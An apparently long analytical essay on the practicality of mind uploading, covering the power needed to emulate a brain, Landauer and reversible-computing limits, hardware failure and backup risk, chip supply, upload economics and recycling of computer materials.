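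The simulation ran at 24 petaflop/s, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, so the program used around 1% of it. It performed roughly one billion operations per joule, less than a thousandth of what NVIDIA's specification would suggest, though the two figures are for different kinds of arithmetic.

Most of the difficulty comes from moving data. A spike is a tiny message that has to reach thousands of neurons scattered across the machine. Feng and colleagues found that the average message was 357 bytes, while a network link typically needs packets of several thousand bytes to work at full speed. LineShine also reaches only about 1% of its usual score on a standard benchmark that stresses memory and communication, so the problem isn't only in how the brain simulation was written.

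The bottleneck in memory and in the links between chips has been getting worse for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan, a recent supercomputer, calculates about 42,400 times as fast as a leading one from 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

An uploaded person would probably make this worse. Feng and colleagues' program saves memory by regenerating synapses from a formula when it needs them, instead of storing them all. This works because the synapses only have to follow realistic statistics. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that an earlier simulation of the same number of neurons, on 14,012 GPUs, also didn't store individual synapses. A particular person's synapses presumably hold that person's memories, and no short formula would reproduce them.

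Storing 100 trillion synapses at ten bytes each would take a petabyte, or the fast memory of about 3,500 Rubin GPUs. Including their share of the data centre's power, those GPUs would use close to 9 megawatts at full load. They would draw less in practice because they would be idle much of the time, but still far more than the 625 watts needed for the arithmetic alone. Slower memory would use less power per byte, but the mind would run more slowly.

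Speed also affects how much energy a simulation uses. Golosio and colleagues simulated part of a macaque monkey's visual cortex, with 24 billion synapses, on 32 older GPUs. Each second of brain activity took about 15 seconds to simulate. Those GPUs draw roughly 250 to 300 watts each, so a simulated second used around 130 kilojoules. If energy use scales with the number of synapses, simulating a human brain in real time on that hardware would take about half a gigawatt.

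Adding detail to the neurons costs much more. A recent simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used most of the machine, which draws about 30 megawatts at full load, for 9 million detailed neurons. LineShine ran nearly 10,000 times as many simple neurons on similar power. (This is only a rough guide to the price of detail, since it ignores how long each run took per simulated second.)

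All of these machines are general-purpose computers. Neuromorphic chips put memory and calculation side by side and work only when a spike arrives, much as a brain does. IBM's TrueNorth chip from 2014 has a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and uses about 70 milliwatts. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 of these chips, which would use only 27 kilowatts in total. But TrueNorth's neurons are very simple, its synapses don't learn, and the total leaves out the power needed to carry signals between the chips. The figure is therefore more useful as a sign of how much power special hardware could save than as an estimate of what an uploaded person would need.

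### Krauss's 10 terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss was much more pessimistic. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity then used. By his figure, a brain uses about 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. That would take 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss thought 40 doublings very unlikely without a change in the basic way computers work.

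Sandberg replies in *Energetics of the brain and AI* by working backwards from the 10 terawatts. Computers at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so Krauss's computer would perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With more efficient GPUs, the same power would allow 10²². Most published estimates of the brain's capacity are lower, and one collection of them has a median of 10¹⁸. Sandberg says one can get any power estimate by choosing the number of operations first.

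Sandberg also disputes the three-year doubling time, citing a historical trend of 1.57 years. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips suggest that the actual doubling time has so far been between the two. But even 10²² operations per second would now take about 6 gigawatts, over a thousand times less than Krauss's figure. The gap between computers and brains was enormous, as Krauss said, but he was wrong to treat 10 terawatts as a reasonably firm estimate of it.

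Part of Sandberg's reply supports the case for artificial intelligence more than the case for uploading. A computer can sort a thousand numbers almost instantly, while a person might take an hour, so a machine can sometimes do a mental task with far less work than a brain. An emulation can't take that shortcut, because it has to reproduce the way the brain does the task. It can still use simpler equations for each neuron, if they turn out to be accurate enough. Some models need only 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200.

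### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

Better hardware could cut the power, but erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

Imagine a memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box of volume *V*, with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule to the left side without knowing where it started. They can take out the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule in volume *v* at temperature *T* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The work needed to squeeze it from *V* to *V*/2 is

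∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* = *kT* ln 2

with the integral running from *V*/2 to *V*. The molecule ends up at the same temperature, so all of that work leaves the box as heat.

Erasing a bit releases heat, however the memory is designed. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that requires at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

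At body temperature (310 kelvin), the limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²², more than double the correct figure, because the post puts the limit at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The formula gives this value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so it was probably a calculator error.

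The NVIDIA data centre uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is some two million times the limit even if every operation has to erase 100 bits. A computer working at the limit and erasing 100 bits per operation could run a mind that needs 10¹⁸ operations per second on 0.3 watts, and one that needs 10²² on 3 kilowatts. A mind that needs 10³⁰ would still take 300 gigawatts.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower at lower temperatures, so a colder computer can erase bits with less energy. On Earth, however, a refrigerator has to pump the computer's heat out to warmer surroundings. If the computer runs at the minimum, even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the cooling saves. Such a computer saves energy overall only if it can release its heat somewhere naturally cold.

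### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't necessarily have to erase much. Ordinary computers erase information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. If it outputs 0, any of three inputs could have produced that result, and the information about which one did is lost.

Reversible computing uses logic gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes in three bits and puts out three. It leaves two of them unchanged and flips the third only if both of those are 1. Applying the gate again undoes it, and if the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. A reversible computer can run a whole program with such gates, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards to return its working memory to its original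 state. This takes extra memory and about twice as many steps, and the computer has to run slowly because its circuits lose more energy to resistance when they switch quickly.

Sandberg points out that some erasing remains. Heat and noise sometimes flip a bit, and a computer that corrects the mistake has to erase the record of it. If each correction erases ten bits, a computer that makes one mistake per million operations erases only one bit per 100,000 operations. If it makes one mistake per ten operations, it erases one bit per operation and loses much of the advantage. A person who kept having new experiences would also need a regular supply of blank memory, and wiping old memory to provide it takes *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit.

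Reversible computing could in principle let an uploaded mind use much less energy than the ordinary Landauer figures, but thinking would still take some energy. It also wouldn't help a mind that must run on today's hardware, which still uses so much more energy than the Landauer limit that ordinary engineering has plenty of room to improve it.

### Whether the brain is already about as good as it gets

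Jacob Cannell is less hopeful about how much any hardware could improve on the brain. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell's long post on the forum LessWrong, as making the radical claim that the brain is on the "Pareto frontier" of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning that no design can do better on one of these without doing worse on another. Cannell thinks physics sets this limit, so engineers couldn't get around it.

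For uploading this would cut both ways. If Cannell is right, an emulation that ran as fast as a brain could probably never use much less than 20 watts. But a brain so close to the limit also can't be doing a vast number of operations on its 20 watts. Cannell infers that it does no more than roughly what a current GPU does, which would put an uploaded mind near the cheap end of the table and make 10³⁰ operations per second look absurd. (A brain's chemistry may still be expensive to imitate on a computer, even if the brain gets it nearly for nothing.)

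How close the brain is to the Landauer limit is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as an operation. Sandberg suggests treating each synapse as a compartment in a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which takes 1.2 million operations per second. With the corrected Landauer figure, the brain's energy budget allows about 8 million erasures per synapse per second. If each operation erased seven bits, the synapse would be roughly at the limit.

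Sandberg also looks at how fast a network of neurons loses information about its own past. In one simple mathematical model, the loss is about one bit per spike. For a whole brain this comes to 100 billion bits per second, and erasing bits at that rate would take a minimum of 0.3 billionths of a watt. By this estimate, the brain uses about 70 billion times the minimum.

Critics of Cannell raised a related objection about the chemistry. A synapse pumps thousands of ions and signalling molecules in and out to send one signal, and the critics asked why the computation needs so many. Cannell's claims got little detailed scrutiny at first, so another post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, offered money to anyone who would check the physics. Its writer was impressed by the analysis but said they couldn't judge whether it was correct.

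A claim about the best possible hardware has little bearing on the next few decades, when an emulation would most likely use far more power than a brain.

### Slower minds and paused ones

A living brain can't save much energy by taking it easy, but an uploaded mind could. If a mind needs *N* operations for each second of experience, and the hardware does *η* operations per joule, then running it at a fraction *s* of normal speed takes a power of

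*P* = *sN*/*η*

A mind that needs 625 kilowatts at normal speed would need 6.25 kilowatts at a hundredth of that speed. The mind would not feel slow to itself, but a century would pass outside for every year it experienced, and an hour's meeting with people who have bodies would seem to last 36 seconds. Uploaded researchers who thought a thousand times faster than people, as in some accounts of the Singularity, would need 625 megawatts each.

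Running slowly reduces the power a mind needs, but by this formula each year of experience still takes 5.5 gigawatt-hours, whether it lasts one calendar year or a hundred. Slowing down is therefore very useful to a mind powered by a limited flow of sunlight. If the mind depends on a fixed stock of fuel, slowing down makes the fuel last longer but doesn't increase the total amount of experience it can support.

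Running a mind more slowly can also reduce the energy per thought somewhat. Slower chips can work at a lower voltage, and the energy for each switch is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. At 80% of the speed and 80% of the voltage, a chip uses about half the power. But chips leak current and have to keep their memory powered however slowly they calculate. An operator would often do better to run slow minds in turns on one machine at full speed, saving each mind's state to storage between turns.

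A paused mind uses no computing power, and storing its state takes little or no electricity, though the stored copy will eventually degrade without maintenance. A solar-powered data centre could pause everyone at night and do without most of its batteries. This considerably weakens the argument from expensive energy, because an emulation can survive interruptions that would kill a person.

### Does the need for energy rule out uploading?

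The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks energy is a problem for uploading in principle, as well as for its budget. Thagard's target is substrate independence, the view that thinking and computing don't depend on any particular physical material. If minds are substrate independent, a person's mind could run on silicon as well as on neurons. Thagard argues as follows:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
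2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Here, "A depends on B" means that changes in B cause important changes in A. Thagard admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because such dependence may not carry over from one step to the next. He also concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, perhaps not in all.

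The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy. Thagard thinks our ancestors could support bigger brains only after cooking gave them more energy from food. He cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that a brain-sized artificial network would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, and notes that neuromorphic chips would need much less.

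Defenders of substrate independence often appeal to the mathematics of computation, which shows that any universal computer can run the same programs as any other. Thagard replies that the mathematics leaves out time and energy. Two machines can compute the same thing while one takes far longer and uses far more power. The extra time can be fatal to an animal that needs to recognise a predator.

Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that imitate them perfectly. The person would act the same throughout and notice nothing, so the material doesn't seem to matter. Thagard objects to this argument too, saying that chips are too big to fit among the neurons, run at different speeds and need a different energy supply. Artificial hearts have had similar trouble with power, and after decades doctors still use them only as temporary replacements.

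The premises seem right, but they don't fully support Thagard's conclusion. Substrate independence could mean that the choice of material makes no practical difference, which is implausible given how much electricity supercomputers use. It could also mean that different materials can carry out the same process, perhaps using very different amounts of energy. Petrol and electric cars, for example, get their energy in different ways but can make the same trip. Most hopes for uploading rest on the second, weaker claim, and a difference in energy use doesn't refute it.

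The objection about speed is also weaker for uploads than for animals. An emulation in a simulated environment can run at whatever pace its power supply allows, because any simulated predator slows down with it. The usual plan is to scan the whole brain and run the model somewhere else, so the chips don't need to fit inside a skull.

Thagard also gives another argument for the stronger conclusion. The mechanisms behind consciousness use a lot of energy, and he suggests that they might depend on the kind that brains get from glucose. If so, a perfect emulation could do everything the person did and still not be conscious. But this is a separate hypothesis about consciousness, and the brain's high energy use is little evidence for it, since kidneys use a lot of glucose too.

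The wider dispute continues. Thagard builds on work by the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who argue that very different materials perform the same mental function much less often than people think. Ken Aizawa and Mazviita Chirimuuta have published replies to Polger and Shapiro, and others such as Gualtiero Piccinini hold that computation is "medium independent", which is close to the view Thagard rejects. Thagard doesn't claim to have shown that artificial intelligence is impossible, and says that whether computers can reproduce human thought is an empirical question.

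Even if a mind can in principle run on a computer, faithful emulation could require so much detail that uploading is impractical. An emulation that needed 10³⁰ operations per second would be out of reach on anything like present hardware. One that needed 10¹⁸ would be expensive to run, at least until chips improved.

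## Keeping a mind running on hardware that wears out

An uploaded mind could have all the electricity it needs and still die if its computer broke. Scaruffi (2018) thinks this is a good reason to doubt that uploading would make anyone immortal, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*. Most appliances fail within a decade, and computers last only a few years. The data on a twenty-year-old floppy disk is probably lost, and even if a file survives, there may be no program left that can open it.

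Data can still be lost when a cloud company is responsible for moving it to newer machines and formats, which is the solution Scaruffi expects believers in the Singularity to propose. In March 2019 the social network MySpace announced that it had lost all the music people had uploaded before 2015, so a song from 2014 had lasted about five years. Scaruffi contrasts this with a hymn on a clay tablet from around the 14th century BC, and advises anyone who wants immortality to use paper or clay.

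The comparison is a little unfair, since the tablets in museums are the few that survived. MySpace also blamed the loss on a move to new servers, so the cause was careless copying more than worn-out machines. About 490,000 of the songs later turned up because some researchers had downloaded them years before.

### A device, a copy and a running mind

Cannon (2010) gives the usual reply in *6 Reasons You Might Upload Yourself Into a Computer*, which is that information can outlast the hardware storing it. Cannon can still open documents written in elementary school 25 years earlier, although the hardware that holds them has changed at least a handful of times. Living bodies also last by constantly replacing their materials.

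A device, such as a chip or hard drive, will eventually fail. A stored copy is the information that describes a mind at one moment, and it can outlast every device it has been on if somebody keeps copying it to a new one before the old one fails. A running mind needs both that information and a working computer.

A running mind changes all the time, so its backups go out of date. If the computer fails and the latest backup is a day old, the person loses a day. The economist Robin Hanson thinks many uploads would come to accept this, and in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) he compares it to being too drunk to remember a party.

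### How long the hardware lasts

Estimates of how long GPUs last in AI data centres vary widely. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, gives them one to three years because they run hot and almost constantly. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces that figure to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet, and operators' records don't support it. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, technicians replaced six of 1,056 GPUs. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the older A100 chips and 0.82% for the newer H100s, although the H100s had run for only 146 days.

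Cloud companies have retired several older GPU models after seven to nine years, and Zeoli says none of them went because the chips had stopped working. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, and manufacturers eventually stop updating the software for old ones. (Investors are also arguing about how long AI chips last, but mostly because the answer affects reported profits. As Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, a chip that still works may not be earning enough.)

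Failures add up over a long life. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses nearly seven years of records from 19,319 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. About 22% had at least one serious failure, usually a memory error too large for the chip to correct. GPUs in the top cages of the cabinets did worse than those at the bottom, probably because they ran hotter. Heat speeds up most of the ways chips age. Electric current gradually shifts the metal atoms in the wiring, the thin insulation inside transistors breaks down, and repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder. Sudden changes in load also damage the rest of the building, according to Malik (2026) in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. Fans and hard drives have moving parts that wear out, and flash memory wears a little each time it stores something new.

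A large machine also stops much more often than its parts need replacing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Meta's AI training runs, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and that hardware caused 78% of them. On 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes.

At those rates, a mind that needed 3,500 GPUs to hold its synapses in fast memory would stop one to three times a day. Most stops would need only a restart. Going by the figures from Delta, technicians would have to replace only about 13 to 29 of its GPUs a year.

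Spare machines make the stops less disruptive. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that a typical GPU server on Delta was available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, 3,500 GPUs would fill about 440 servers, and without spares all 440 would be working at once only 11% of the time. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity. Meta's engineers raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44% to 80% by dividing their GPUs into groups that can keep running when another group fails. An uploaded mind could similarly run in step on two sets of hardware, at twice the cost.

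Errors that don't stop the machine are more worrying. Salpekar and colleagues traced one such error to 32 of the two trillion numbers in an AI model, which had suddenly become enormous. Similar damage to an emulation might change a memory or a habit, and the next backup would save the damage. Operators can catch many of these errors by running the same calculation on several chips and comparing the answers. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta does this and shuts out any server with a GPU whose answer differs from those of all its neighbours. Keeping old backups for a long time would also make sense.

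Storage is more reliable. The data storage company Backblaze (2026) reports that its 341,263 hard drives failed at a rate of 1.24% a year in the first quarter of 2026. One model with an average age of about nine years had a rate only slightly higher, at 1.43%, while the worst model's rate was nearly 5%. The petabyte needed to store a person's synapses fits on 42 of Backblaze's 24-terabyte drives, and about one of those would fail every two years.

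### Three copies

Suppose a mind has three stored copies in different places. Each copy fails independently at a rate *λ* of 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5% yearly chance. An operator replaces a failed copy from a surviving one, which takes time *τ*.

One of the three copies fails, on average, 3*λ* times a year. The chance that one of the other two fails while the operator is replacing it is about 2*λτ*, and the chance that the last one then fails before a replacement is ready is about *λτ*. Multiplying these gives the yearly risk of losing all three:

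3*λ* × 2*λτ* × *λτ* = 6*λ*³*τ*²

(This assumes the operator replaces one copy at a time. Replacing both lost copies at once would halve the risk.)

| Time to replace a failed copy | Yearly risk of losing all three |
|---|---|
| One day | 6 in a billion |
| One month | 5 in a million |
| One year | 1 in 1,300 |

So replacement doesn't have to be very fast. But if it stops altogether, the first copy fails after about 6.7 years on average, the second 10 years after that, and the last another 20 years later, so the mind is gone after about 37 years. Starting with more copies helps surprisingly little. Without replacement, a mind with a hundred copies would last 104 years on average, and one with a million only 288.

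Replacement alone wouldn't keep the mind going forever either. With a fixed number of copies, there is always a small chance each year that they all fail together, and given unlimited time they will. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proves that a mind can avoid this if the number of copies keeps growing, even if only with the logarithm of time.

For example, suppose the operator replaces lost copies once a year, starts with three, and adds one more after 10 years, 100 years, 1,000 years and so on. Each stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, but the extra copy makes the yearly risk 20 times smaller, so the total risk in each stage is half that of the previous stage. The chance of ever losing every copy is about 0.2%, and after a billion years the operator would have only 12 copies to maintain.

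### When all the copies fail together

The calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. Sandberg and Armstrong acknowledge that in reality shared causes will probably dominate. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying all the copies would pose about 180,000 times the risk of losing three independent copies with daily replacement. Adding a fourth copy that the same disaster would destroy would barely reduce the overall risk.

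A software fault can make many drives fail together. In the Meta run, a bug in the built-in software stopped some solid-state drives from storing anything new. Hardware of the same design can also share a weakness. Backblaze found two mechanical faults in a single model of hard drive, one of which appeared when the drives were turned off and on again. The company restarted the drives less often and kept them in reserve while it investigated. Someone who stored minds on switched-off drives to save electricity might not discover such a fault until they tried to wake the minds.

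The backup system can fail too, for instance by not detecting that a copy has been lost. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several independent backup systems, plus another system to replace any that break.

Scaruffi worries most about deliberate attacks, since malicious software can reach millions of computers within seconds. A copy that isn't connected to any network is much safer. But every extra copy can also be stolen, and Hanson warns that if pirates stole just one copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. People who want many backups therefore have to pay to guard them all.

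War and bankruptcy can also destroy copies that look independent. Three data centres in three cities may belong to one company, and if it fails, its creditors may switch off all three. Spreading copies across different companies, countries, hardware and software would help, but not much if industrial civilisation collapsed. Sandberg suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the best protection against bad luck on that scale is probably to have backup civilisations, which could resettle the places where others had failed.

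### What a replacement chip requires

An operator can replace a failed copy in a day only if a spare machine is available. Spare machines need advanced chips, which are among the hardest things to make.

The silicon must be so pure that at most about one atom in a billion is something else. Manufacturers grow it into crystals, slice these into wafers, and build the circuits in dozens of layers, which takes months. For the finest layers they use extreme ultraviolet lithography. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and extremely smooth mirrors then project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the main supplier of these machines and depends on specialist suppliers, including the German company Zeiss for the mirrors. A chip plant can cost tens of billions of dollars. Three companies make nearly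 all the fast memory that AI chips use.

A helium shortage, for example, can disrupt chipmaking. Chip plants use helium to carry heat away from chips during manufacture. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's supply, and the war with Iran has largely cut that off by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes physicist Moses Chan as saying that neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

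Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, was especially exposed. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). To protect their own supplies, Russia then restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The United States had finished selling off its national helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026, its Energy Department put helium on a list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

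Even so, chip production has held up fairly well. Sophia Hayes, a chemist, told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. The memory maker SK Hynix said it had several suppliers and enough helium in stock. This suggests that chip supply has weak points, but gives less reason to think it would collapse quickly.

Helium supply is a longer-term problem, though, because most helium is a by-product of natural gas production. If gas ran out or demand for it ended, people would have to get helium another way or use much less.

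If nobody made any more chips, it seems plausible that a mind could last a few decades. At the replacement rates on Delta, a 3,500-GPU mind would need about 1,300 to 2,900 spare GPUs for a century, fewer than it already uses. That estimate is probably much too optimistic, because nobody has run these chips for 50 years, failure rates usually rise with age, and the spares would age in storage. Power supplies, network equipment and cooling pumps would also need replacing. The mind might last longer if it ran slowly on older kinds of chip, which are easier to make. Dead hardware also contains materials for new chips, if anyone can recover them.

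### Storing a mind for centuries

If people couldn't keep a mind running, they might still be able to store it. Microsoft's Project Silica stores data in glass, using a laser to make tiny marks in many layers inside a plate about the size of a coaster. Each plate holds several terabytes and needs no electricity to keep its data. Tests that speed up ageing suggest the plates should last at least 10,000 years.

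A one-petabyte record of a person's synapses would take about 200 glass plates at five terabytes each, which would fit on a bookshelf. The original images of the brain would fill hundreds of millions of plates. Nobody can change the marks in the glass, so the plates would store a mind as it was at one moment, and later memories would need new plates.

A copy stored in glass is less likely to decay, but someone still has to be able to read it. The Rosetta Stone, one of Scaruffi's examples of durable writing, survived more than a thousand years in which nobody could understand its hieroglyphs. Scholars deciphered them partly because the stone also had the same text in Greek. The clay tablet with the hymn has lasted even longer, and musicologists still disagree about the tune.

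People who found a stored mind would have to build a suitable microscope, work out the file format, and learn which numbers stood for which parts of a brain. The archive's makers could help by including plain-language instructions and the emulator's source code. To run the mind, the finders would then need a computer with a petabyte of fast memory, and therefore most of the industry that had disappeared, so a society with good microscopes but no chip plants could read the file without being able to run it.

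Future people would also have to want to wake the stored minds. A museum might wake one out of interest, but waking a billion would add a large, permanent electricity cost.

### Who pays for the upkeep

Hanson wrote that backups would allow "near immortality for those who could afford it". He also argued on economic grounds that most uploads might barely be able to afford to live.

Human workers take about two decades to grow up and learn a trade. An upload who is a good contract lawyer could make another as soon as there was a computer to run the copy on. Many people might refuse to copy themselves for low pay, but a few who didn't mind could keep making copies, borrowing to pay for the hardware, until the wage for contract lawyers fell to the least that any of them would accept. Hanson expects the upload population to end up mostly people who value life even when it is hard, since they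 would make the most copies.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to roughly the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of training costs. This is subsistence income for an upload, and he argues that wages would tend towards it however productive the uploads were.

At present prices, an upload would need roughly $24,000 a year to subsist, on the lowest estimate of the computation a brain requires. That would rent one H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, at the price of about $2.75 an hour that Zeoli gives for September 2026. A mind that needed 3,500 GPUs would have to earn $84 million a year at the same price, which is more than anyone would pay it to draw up contracts.

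An upload on a subsistence income would have nothing saved for emergencies. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026. An upload who lived on savings could deal with such a rise by thinking more slowly, but one who worked for a living would also get less done and earn less. Hanson says that copies who ran out of money would be "evicted" from their hardware. (If enough of them left, wages would presumably recover for the rest.)

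Uploads who owned assets could do much better. Hanson expects total wealth to grow even as wages fall, so people with shares and property could get richer without working. Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, quotes Hanson's view that an upload who limited copying might turn a small nest egg into "fabulous wealth". By this argument, a long life as an upload would depend mainly on owning investments and not dividing them among many copies of oneself.

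Hanson accepts that governments could keep pay higher with minimum wage laws, and he would rather they tax uploads and copying than ban them. A ban in one country might only move the copying to another.

The argument assumes that uploading arrives before human-level AI, because otherwise the contract lawyers would be competing with software that doesn't need to imitate a brain. But AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. If AI could do the same work on less hardware, wages could fall below what an upload needs to keep running, and even the most willing worker would depend on savings or charity.

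An evicted upload needn't die, since storing its petabyte of data costs very little compared with running it. But it would have no income, and employers would have little reason to pay to wake it when cheap workers were already running.

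## Whether machines could recycle their own materials

A dead server still contains nearly all the atoms it had when it was new. Defenders of uploading can therefore reply that a society of machines wouldn't need endless fresh material, because it could rebuild its hardware from its own scrap:

1. Using a computer doesn't destroy the atoms in it.
2. With enough energy, machines can separate any mixture into its elements.
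3. Sunlight can supply that energy for as long as the Sun shines.
4. Machines can make everything needed to turn the elements back into computers, including more machines.
5. So the society can keep renewing its hardware for as long as the Sun lasts.

The atoms last, with small exceptions (nuclear reactors change some of them, and a little hydrogen and helium escapes into space). Most of the disagreement is about how completely machines could separate their scrap and whether they could make all their own equipment.

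### The energy it takes to separate a mixture

Erasing a bit takes energy because it squeezes a molecule into a smaller space. Separating a mixture takes energy for the same reason. If copper makes up a fraction *x* of the atoms in a mixture, each copper atom has 1/*x* times as much room to wander in as it would have in pure copper. Squeezing it back takes at least *kT* ln(1/*x*). For a mole of copper, which is 63.5 grams, the minimum is

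*RT* ln(1/*x*)

where *R* is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. (The formula assumes an ideal, dilute mixture.)

At one part per million and room temperature, this comes to 34 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.5 megajoules per kilogram. An electric kettle uses that much in four or five minutes.

Real copper production takes roughly 30 to 60 megajoules per kilogram, even though it starts from ore that is thousands of times richer than one part per million. The theoretical minimum counts only the copper, while a real plant has to handle everything the copper is mixed with. Grinding hard rock takes around 50 megajoules per tonne, so the cost of grinding alone rises in proportion to the amount of rock:

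| Copper in the mixture | Theoretical minimum per kg of copper | Grinding alone, per kg of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (a typical circuit board) | 0.06 megajoules | 0.25 megajoules |
| 0.5% (average ore) | 0.2 megajoules | 10 megajoules |
| 50 parts per million (ordinary rock) | 0.4 megajoules | 1,000 megajoules |
| 1 part per million | 0.5 megajoules | 50,000 megajoules |

At a concentration of one part per million, grinding takes nearly 100,000 times the minimum energy. A better process might avoid grinding, but the minimum is a poor guide to how much energy recycling will actually use.

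These costs are small compared with the energy needed to run a mind, provided the scrap stays concentrated. The 3,500 GPUs that could hold a person's synapses in fast memory would use about 1.4 million gigajoules in five years at full load. Suppose they and their racks weigh 100 tonnes. Producing 100 tonnes of metal at 50 megajoules per kilogram takes 5,000 gigajoules, less than 0.4% of the running energy. But if the machines let all that metal disperse to one part per million and then had to grind it out again, the grinding would take over three times as much energy as running the mind. (Making chips out of the purified materials takes a lot more energy, whether the materials are new or recycled.)

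### How small losses add up

The recovery rate is the share of a material in discarded equipment that recyclers regain in usable form. If it is *r*, a fraction *rⁿ* of the original material is left after *n* rebuilds. A society that rebuilt its hardware every five years would rebuild it 20 times in a century.

| Recovery rate | Left after a century | Time until half is gone | Fresh supply needed per century to hold the stock constant |
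|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 68 years | 100% of the stock |
| 99% | 82% | 345 years | 20% of the stock |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 3,500 years | 2% of the stock |

The last column follows from a simple balance. With a stock *M* and hardware that lasts *L* years, each rebuild loses (1 − *r*)*M*, so the society needs fresh material at a yearly rate of

(1 − *r*)*M*/*L*

A mind with 100 tonnes of hardware, replaced every five years, would lose a tonne of material a year at 95% recovery and 200 kilograms a year at 99%. If the hardware lasted ten years, both losses would halve.

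Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, uses the same kind of balance for a settlement in space and adds a term for growth. Growth can easily matter more than losses. If the stock of hardware grew by 3% a year, the 100-tonne mind's share of that growth would be another three tonnes a year. Even perfect recycling couldn't supply this, because old equipment contains only enough material to replace itself.

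High recovery rates are hard to reach because each step of recycling loses some material. If recyclers collect 95% of the equipment, sort 95% of what they collect and refine 95% of what they sort, they recover 86% overall. Recovering 99% overall would require about 99.7% at each step. Recovery rates also differ between elements, and a computer that needs tantalum can't use spare copper in its place.

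### What happens to old electronics now

Present recycling rates are far below these. According to the United Nations report *The global E-waste Monitor 2024* (ITU and UNITAR, 2024), the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, up 82% from 2010, and was on course for 82 million by 2030. Only about 22% of the 2022 waste was documented as properly collected and recycled. A society of uploaded minds that recovered 22% of its hardware at each rebuild would have less than 5% of the original hardware left after ten years.

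Recycled electronics met only 1% of the demand for rare earth elements, which are metals used in products such as magnets. That share differs from the recovery rate because demand was also growing. Recyclers recover roughly half of the copper in discarded products of all kinds, but generally less than 1% of the gallium, indium and tantalum.

Europe does somewhat better at collection. *EU's growing tech demand fuels e-waste surge, but collection lags behind* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that EU countries collected 12.3 kilograms of electronic waste per person in 2024, while companies sold 32.4 kilograms of new equipment per person. Most of the new equipment will stay in use for years, so the gap isn't all lost material.

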